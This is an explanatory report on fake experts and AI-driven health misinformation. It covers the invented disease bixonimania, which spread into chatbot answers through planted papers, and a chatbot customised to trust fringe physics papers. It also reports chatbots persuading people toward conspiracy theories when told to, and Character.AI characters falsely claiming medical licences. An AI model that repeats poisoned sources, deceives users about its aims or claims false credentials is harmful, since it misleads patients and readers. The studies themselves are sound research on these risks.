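Chatbots soon began describing bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. Some of the questions named the condition. When Osmanović Thunström described only symptoms, a chatbot first suggested likelier causes, such as allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

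She designed the test to show how text from the web ends up in a model's training data. But companies usually need months to train and release a model, and these answers came within weeks of the first blog post. The chatbots had probably found the fake sources through a web search.

In November 2024, the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) called the invented condition bixonimania "an emerging form" of the problem and cited one of the fake papers. Their patients with severe dark circles spent more time looking at screens, so bixonimania offered a convenient explanation. *Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026.

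Evidence supports only some of the steps in the account that a fake source misled a chatbot, the chatbot misled some doctors, and the doctors' article then misled more chatbots.

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Fake papers go online | Observed, since the researchers posted them |
| Chatbots describe the disease as real | Observed, but without a count of how often |
| A chatbot leads doctors to the fake paper | Not observed. The article doesn't explain how its authors found it |
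| A journal article cites the fake paper | Observed |
| The citation makes chatbots surer | Osmanović Thunström's view, without a published before-and-after test |
| A patient believes it and is harmed | Not observed |

The authors may have found the paper with an ordinary search engine. Even so, two blog posts and two joke-filled papers were enough to get an invented disease, bixonimania, into several chatbots' answers. It helped that nobody else had written about the disease, so a search could find nothing to contradict these sources.

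### Fringe physics in an ordinary chatbot

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) say they think models are open to this kind of deception because they lack scientists' experience. Scientists know which papers to ignore because they have spent years talking to other scientists in their field. Collins and colleagues think a language model usually gives mainstream answers only because mainstream science dominates what people have written online.

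To show how easily someone could change those answers, the researchers picked ten papers on each of two topics from viXra, an online archive for physics outside the mainstream. They uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT running GPT-5.1 and instructed it to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to cite viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and they didn't have to retrain the model.

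One topic was the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure it but can't derive it from a deeper theory. When asked whether it can be expressed through the Madelung constant, a number from the study of crystals, the standard ChatGPT answered that there was no known relationship. Two experts gave that answer 7 and 8 out of 10. The customised version answered yes, and both experts gave it zero. The standard version generally scored between 6 and 10, and the customised one between 0 and 2.

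This shows that someone with no special access can build a fluent false expert in a few days, and that a user who didn't know about the model's instructions to trust fringe papers would have little reason to suspect it. Because of those instructions, it doesn't show that the papers deceived the model. The standard version's marks also count against a strong reading of the argument, since it rejected the fringe claims without any personal contact with physicists.

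Another test better supports Collins and colleagues' argument. They asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory, involving a neutron star ten times as heavy as the Sun. Only one or two pointed out that neutron stars can't be that heavy, and none pointed out that LIGO couldn't have detected the system described. The request may have encouraged the models to accept the premise, but a physicist would probably have objected.

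### When the chatbot corrects the person

Chatbots have a much better record on familiar falsehoods. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

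Chatbots' ability to reduce belief in conspiracy theories doesn't seem to depend on people deferring to a machine. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human. But chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. In experiments by Costello and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o talked with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. It raised their belief about as much when told to argue for the theory as it lowered it when told to argue against it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting the theory.

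Even small, old models can tell many false claims from true ones. Kanaan and colleagues had three models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, use a seven-point scale to rate credible news stories and false claims that fact-checkers had examined. On average, all three rated the news stories more than two points higher than the false claims. Dr Gómez's fruit cure resembles many myths that doctors have publicly rejected, so a current chatbot would probably tell a patient not to believe it.

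A chatbot that can search the web could also check whether a doctor is licensed, or find an investigation that has already exposed him. The experiments on titles didn't give models this option, so they may exaggerate how much a false title would sway a current system. In the closest substitute, Ping and colleagues gave the models the verified answer in advance. Models then accepted 1.3% of false claims in a first message, compared with 3.7% without the answer. The answer helped much less when a user contradicted the models, which then accepted 6.3% of false claims with it and 7.8% without it.

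Searching also helps only if somebody has put the truth online. After *Nature* reported on the bixonimania test in April 2026, several chatbots began giving corrected answers. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) three days after that report. The paper had been online for almost two years.

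## What helps people and institutions check a claimed expert

Like chatbots, people who search the web can find the truth about a claimed expert only if someone has published it online. Their success also depends on how they search and whether anyone else has checked the expert first. Readers can do some of this work themselves, but schools, platforms, editors and regulators can do more of it or make it easier.

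### Leaving the page

Someone who judges a website by studying it closely sees only what its owner chose to show. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2018) compared how professional fact-checkers, historians and first-year college students judged information online. The historians and students tended to read an unfamiliar site from top to bottom and rarely left it. The fact-checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it. This method, called lateral reading, made them quicker and more accurate than the historians, even though historians analyse documents professionally.

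*Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 87 students on an online nutrition course learned to check a website by looking at what other sources say about it. The teaching took four modules of about an hour each. In one task, students judged a website that rejects mainstream climate science and has financial ties to the fossil fuel industry. Before the modules, 3 of the 87 left the site to look elsewhere. Afterwards 67 did, but only 36 of them questioned the site for a good reason. The other 31 still trusted it or rejected it for an irrelevant reason.

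The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Both climate sites were untrustworthy, so this task can't show whether students got better at recognising a good site. But they did drop some bad rules. For example, the number who trusted a site because its address ended in ".org", which anyone can buy, fell from 23 to 7.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which teachers in an American school district gave 271 high-school students six lessons on fact-checkers' methods. These students improved more than 228 students in ordinary classes. According to *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* (Andrews, 2022), the trained students doubled their scores but still earned only half the possible points.

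### When searching makes things worse

Simply telling people to search online can backfire. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which Americans judged whether popular news articles were true. Professional fact-checkers rated the same articles. The first and fifth experiments compared people who searched online with people who didn't. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how searching changed the share of judgements that an article was true, in percentage points.

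| Experiment | False articles | True articles | Change in discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. New articles, same people | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. The same articles, 3 to 6 months later | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. New articles on Covid, same people | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. New articles, separate groups | +10.7 | +15 | +4 |

The last column is simple subtraction, and differences this small could be due to chance. Searching raised belief in false articles every time, but it usually raised belief in true ones too, so it mostly made people more willing to believe what they read. The worst results came from people who had given an answer before searching. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called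 one true changed theirs to false.

The fifth experiment recorded people's Google searches and the results. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" never did. Reliable outlets hadn't used the phrase, so searching for it turned up sites that repeated the story.

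Both sets of results can hold because the participants had different training and different tasks. Breakstone and colleagues' students had practised looking up who ran a site, and others had already examined the public records of the organisations in their test. Most participants in Aslett and colleagues' experiments had not had hours of training, and were checking whether a new story was true, often when no reliable source had written about it. Someone who searches for the exact words of a false story is likely to find other sites that published it, and may take them for independent confirmation.

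Untrained searching may work well on subjects that reliable sources have covered heavily. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, Kessler and Humprecht (2023) showed 106 people in Switzerland misleading videos about Covid vaccines, then asked them to research the content online. They seldom opened misleading pages and ended up more favourable to the vaccines. Everyone searched, so their views might have recovered from the videos without it. But the contrast suggests that a patient who doubts Dr Gómez should search for his name and for "diet and cancer treatment", and avoid repeating his phrase about starving a tumour.

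### Four checks on one doctor

In an invented example, a patient in Britain sees a video in which Dr Laura Benning, an oncologist at a hospital in Leeds, says her research shows that a mushroom powder can replace chemotherapy. The patient can check the doctor in four steps, and AI-made web pages can interfere with some of them more than others.

| Check | What the patient does | What AI-made pages can do |
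| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional register | Goes directly to the website of the General Medical Council, which licenses British doctors, and looks up the name | They can't add a name to the register, but a copy of it could fool someone who follows a link from the video |
| Employer | Finds the hospital's number independently and asks whether Dr Benning works there | They can't alter a real hospital's records, but they can present an invented clinic with its own staff and phone number |
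| Independent record | Looks for research and news coverage that neither the doctor nor the seller controls | They can defeat this check, with invented papers, profiles and interviews |
| Original statement | Asks the doctor, through the hospital, whether she made the video, and looks for the research it mentions | They can imitate her personal website, but not a reply that comes through the hospital |

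The patient should start with the register, because a search will probably show within minutes if Dr Benning doesn't exist. If a seller is using the name and face of a real Dr Benning, only the last of the four checks will reveal the fraud. That check is also the hardest to carry out, because a busy oncologist may never reply.

The third check has weakened most. NeoMam's *The rise of untraceable experts in UK press* argues that photos, videos and even press appearances no longer prove that a person exists. Newspapers quoted Barbara Santini dozens of times, and Elena Vasquez has papers with permanent identifiers. When a patient finds a clinic's staff page, a journal article and an admiring interview, one operator may have produced all three, in which case they count as a single source.

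A doctor who passes all four checks is real and did make the claim, but she may still be wrong. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) therefore recommends judging a claim separately from the person who makes it, by seeing whether the NHS, a professional body or a reputable medical charity gives similar guidance. It treats advice to abandon prescribed care as a serious warning sign in itself. For a claim as dangerous as Dr Benning's, the patient could do this first and skip the four checks.

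### Teaching people the trick

Most people won't run four checks on every video, so some researchers try to prepare them in advance. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) tested a warning about fake experts. Inoculation aims to help people resist a deceptive argument by first showing them a weakened form of it and explaining what is wrong with it.

In one experiment, 392 Americans read a warning, some misinformation, both or neither. The misinformation came from the website of the Oregon Petition, which has 31,000 signatories. The warning showed an old cigarette advertisement that cited the support of 20,679 physicians. The warning also explained the tactic of using people who only seem to be experts and said that campaigners had used similar tactics on climate change, but it didn't mention the petition.

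Participants then estimated what percentage of scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Without the warning, the petition lowered the average estimate from 54.5% to 44.5%. With the warning, the averages were 50.4% for people who didn't see the petition and 51.6% for those who did. The warning seemed to cancel the petition's effect, though across the whole sample this result could be due to chance. The evidence was stronger among supporters of free markets, whom the petition had swayed most.

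The warning didn't reduce trust in climate scientists, which is some evidence that it didn't make people suspicious of experts in general. But participants never judged a statement by real experts alongside the fake one, so the experiment didn't measure whether they could tell the two apart. People who have learned that long lists of signatories can mislead might also dismiss a sound petition.

Telling people what experts think may work better than warning them about false experts. In a separate experiment by Cook and colleagues, most of the 714 participants read a news article that gave climate scientists and their critics equal space. Those who read only the article estimated agreement among climate scientists at 63.5%. The estimate was 70.0% for those who first read a warning about this kind of coverage, and 86.1% for those who first read that 97% of climate scientists agree. Reporting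 expert agreement works only where researchers have surveyed the field.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured discernment in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They first analysed 214,646 claims in 51 languages that fact-checkers had examined, and sorted the persuasive tactics into 13 groups. About 65% of the claims appealed to authority. Accurate claims about medicine also cite authorities, so such an appeal isn't a sign that a claim is false.

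The researchers then randomly assigned 749 American adults to different briefings or to none. The fullest briefing taught the 13 groups of tactics and reminded people that a persuasive tactic doesn't make a claim false. Participants rated 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false ones on a seven-point scale. The fullest briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80) on topics that participants called unfamiliar and by close to zero on familiar ones.

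Belief in true claims was almost the same in every group, at 5.08 or 5.09, so the briefing didn't simply make people suspicious of everything. But the gain on unfamiliar topics was small. It may also partly reflect who stayed in the study, because 85% of people finished the briefings on tactics, compared with 92% for the others. Guo and colleagues measured familiarity only after the briefing, which could have changed people's answers.

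Their much larger gains came from simulated readers and are not direct evidence about people. When OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated American adults, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 1.29 points, more than five times the human gain. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given the tactics without the reminder, it became worse at telling true from false among unfamiliar claims. Its gap on those claims halved, from 0.88 to 0.44, because it rated true claims lower and false ones no lower.

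All these methods teach people what deception tends to look like. Jones and colleagues' experiments showed that people also learn from finding out when an adviser was wrong. But patients rarely get such feedback on medical advice.

### What an AI label changes

A platform could save its users some effort by labelling AI content. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

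The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made almost no difference compared with no label (0.11 points, 95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly all the participants who saw the label believed it. The labels also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so a label that made people resist them would have turned people against accurate information. The result therefore doesn't show that people ignored a label they should have heeded. The label also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust of machines. Because every message was accurate, the experiment couldn't test whether labels help people reject false ones.

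In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang found that AI labels made people worse at telling accurate posts from false ones. They had 433 people in China rate the credibility of eight AI-written posts about food and disease, four accurate and four false. When a red notice disclosed that AI had generated the text, participants rated accurate posts as less credible and false posts as more credible. The notice may have made readers less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that people tended to believe and false posts that people tended to doubt, so uncertainty alone would have moved both sets of ratings towards the middle of the scale.

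Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes an experiment with labels on AI-generated images. Participants became more likely to believe false claims shown with unlabelled, human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims shown with labelled ones. On a platform that labels AI doctors, a human quack may therefore look more trustworthy, and so may an AI doctor that the platform failed to label.

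Labels seem to work better when they describe a danger than when they describe a method. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent notice that it was an AI. The shift fell to 6.3 points when participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its aim of persuading them. The notice alone gave people little new information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

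Someone scrolling past Dr Gómez may not know that he is AI-made, so a notice could tell viewers more in his case. In the experiments on deepfake warnings, telling viewers that a particular video was fake reduced its influence. Disclosing intent is less promising against fraud, because only the operator knows the AI's instructions and a supplement seller won't volunteer them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also didn't separate true arguments from false ones, so people may have become warier of both.

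### What a watermark proves

A platform has to know that AI made something before it can label it, and the two main ways to record this in the file are watermarks and provenance records. A watermark is a pattern that an AI tool hides in a picture, video or sound and that matching software can detect. A provenance record is a history of the file. A camera or editing program notes where the file came from and what has happened to it, then adds a cryptographic signature. If someone later alters the file or the record, the signature no longer matches.

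Watermarks and provenance records are evidence of origin. A watermark like the one Gemini found in Dr Gómez's video shows that a particular company's tools made or changed at least part of it. A valid provenance record shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file. If the key belongs to a hospital, a patient can be fairly sure that the video came from the hospital.

The absence of a watermark proves much less, since some AI tools don't add one and people can sometimes remove it. Suppose half the doctors' videos in a feed are AI-made and 60% of those carry a watermark that the viewer's software can read. Then about 29% of the videos without a readable watermark (20 of every 70) will still be AI-made. Software that looks for visual signs of AI isn't a fully reliable substitute. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that deepfake detectors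 can lose up to half of their measured performance outside the laboratory.

Provenance records and AI watermarks are most useful against impersonation, where the lie is about who made the video. They can't show that a speaker is competent or that a claim is true. A licensed doctor who says on camera that turmeric cures diabetes can have a perfect provenance record, and a clinic's accurate animation of how to use an inhaler may carry an AI watermark.

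### Checks before publication

An editor who turns away a fake expert protects every reader, including those who would never have checked. Waugh reports that the freelance journalist Rosie Taylor now phones every expert she doesn't already know. One news outlet asked for a mental health commentator's biography, photo and LinkedIn profile, then had the commentator email the journalist directly to confirm the quotes.

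A phone call is a good test of whether someone can answer questions that no publicist prepared, but a live person can still lie. The *Telegraph* withdrew an interview with a supposed banker struggling to pay school fees after finding that he had deceived its reporter about his identity. AI can also clone voices, so it is safer for a reporter to call a number that the expert's employer lists than one in the pitch.

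Requests for experts often pass through several companies, and each may assume that another has done the checking. Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, told Press Gazette that its journalists trust databases, PR agencies and brands to verify the people they put forward, and that in one case those checks had fallen short. The president of the company that owns ResponseSource, a request service, said it had acted against a user who broke its rules. Pressflow screens applicants, which is a stronger safeguard than removing a user after a complaint.

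Two British trade bodies for public relations have asked journalists to look up publicists in their membership registers. *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation* (Waugh, 2026) reports that members must follow a code of conduct and that the public can complain about them. But membership is voluntary, so an honest publicist may be missing from the registers. The registers also cover only the publicist, who may have been fooled by a client.

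### Titles, likenesses and the law

The law can punish false claims about identity more easily than false claims about medicine, because a court can decide whether someone has a licence without settling a scientific dispute. The law can also impose harsher consequences on people who now just open another account when they are caught.

In late April 2026, the American Medical Association called on federal and state lawmakers to close gaps in the laws that protect doctors' identities, act against the makers of deepfakes, and force platforms to take down impersonations faster, according to Axios. It also wants guidance on whether malpractice insurance would cover doctors if patients sue them over a deepfake's advice.

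California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since 1 January 2026, extends the state's bans on falsely implying a medical licence to companies that develop or deploy AI, and lets licensing boards enforce them. In May 2026 legislators were also debating an explicit ban on deepfakes of doctors.

On 5 May 2026, Pennsylvania announced a lawsuit under an older law against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people create chatbot characters and talk to them. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI Over Fake Medical Claim*, some characters claimed to be licensed professionals, including psychiatrists. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one character said it had studied medicine at Imperial College London and gave an investigator a Pennsylvania licence number. The number was invalid, so a search of the state's register would have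 exposed the false claim.

Pennsylvania accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and has asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the conduct while the case continues. The company may argue that users know its characters are fictional. If the state wins, a company could be liable for a chatbot's false title even when nobody at the company wrote it and the advice was sound.

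The European Union's AI Act concentrates on disclosure. Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under this exemption, a newspaper could print a chatbot's comments on gas safety under a false name without breaking the disclosure rule. In the United States, two bills from 2023 would have required similar labels, but Congress didn't pass them, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

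Disclosure rules work mainly on companies that intend to obey them. A chatbot provider with offices in Europe will add the notice, but whoever runs Dr Gómez's profile probably won't. Rules for platforms may reach further, since a platform can remove an account whose owner it can't identify.

### What strict checks cost

Some people who are right can't pass these checks. In 1908 William Gosset, a brewer at Guinness, published what became one of the most widely used tests in statistics. He used the name "Student" because Guinness restricted what its staff could publish. Elisa Perego, an archaeologist who was ill herself, coined the term "long Covid" on Twitter in May 2020, when many doctors were telling patients to expect a quick recovery. A platform that let only verified physicians discuss the disease would have excluded her and still admitted the doctors who were wrong about it.

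Suppose 200 people with credentials and 800 without each make one claim about a new illness, and the first group is right 90% of the time and the second 60%. If a platform shows only claims from people with credentials, the share of displayed claims that are true rises from 66% to 90%, but the platform hides 480 true claims along with 320 false ones. This filter may be worth using for advice on stopping chemotherapy, but it is a bad choice for early reports of a drug's side effects, where researchers can investigate false alarms and a missed warning can be deadly.

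Strict checks are also hardest on people with good reasons to hide their names, such as a nurse who reports unsafe practices at her own hospital. The Conversation adds that patients who distrust health institutions may be responding reasonably to discrimination or dismissive treatment. If only those institutions can certify a speaker, the people they have treated badly will have the most trouble being heard.

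Checks can require proof of a title without making anyone's name public. A rule that anyone who claims to be a doctor must prove it would stop Dr Gómez but not Perego, who never claimed to be one. An editor can inspect the nurse's licence and still keep her name out of the paper, and a platform could confirm that an anonymous account belongs to a licensed physician without naming the physician. Gosset had even less to prove about himself, because other statisticians could check his mathematics without knowing who he was.
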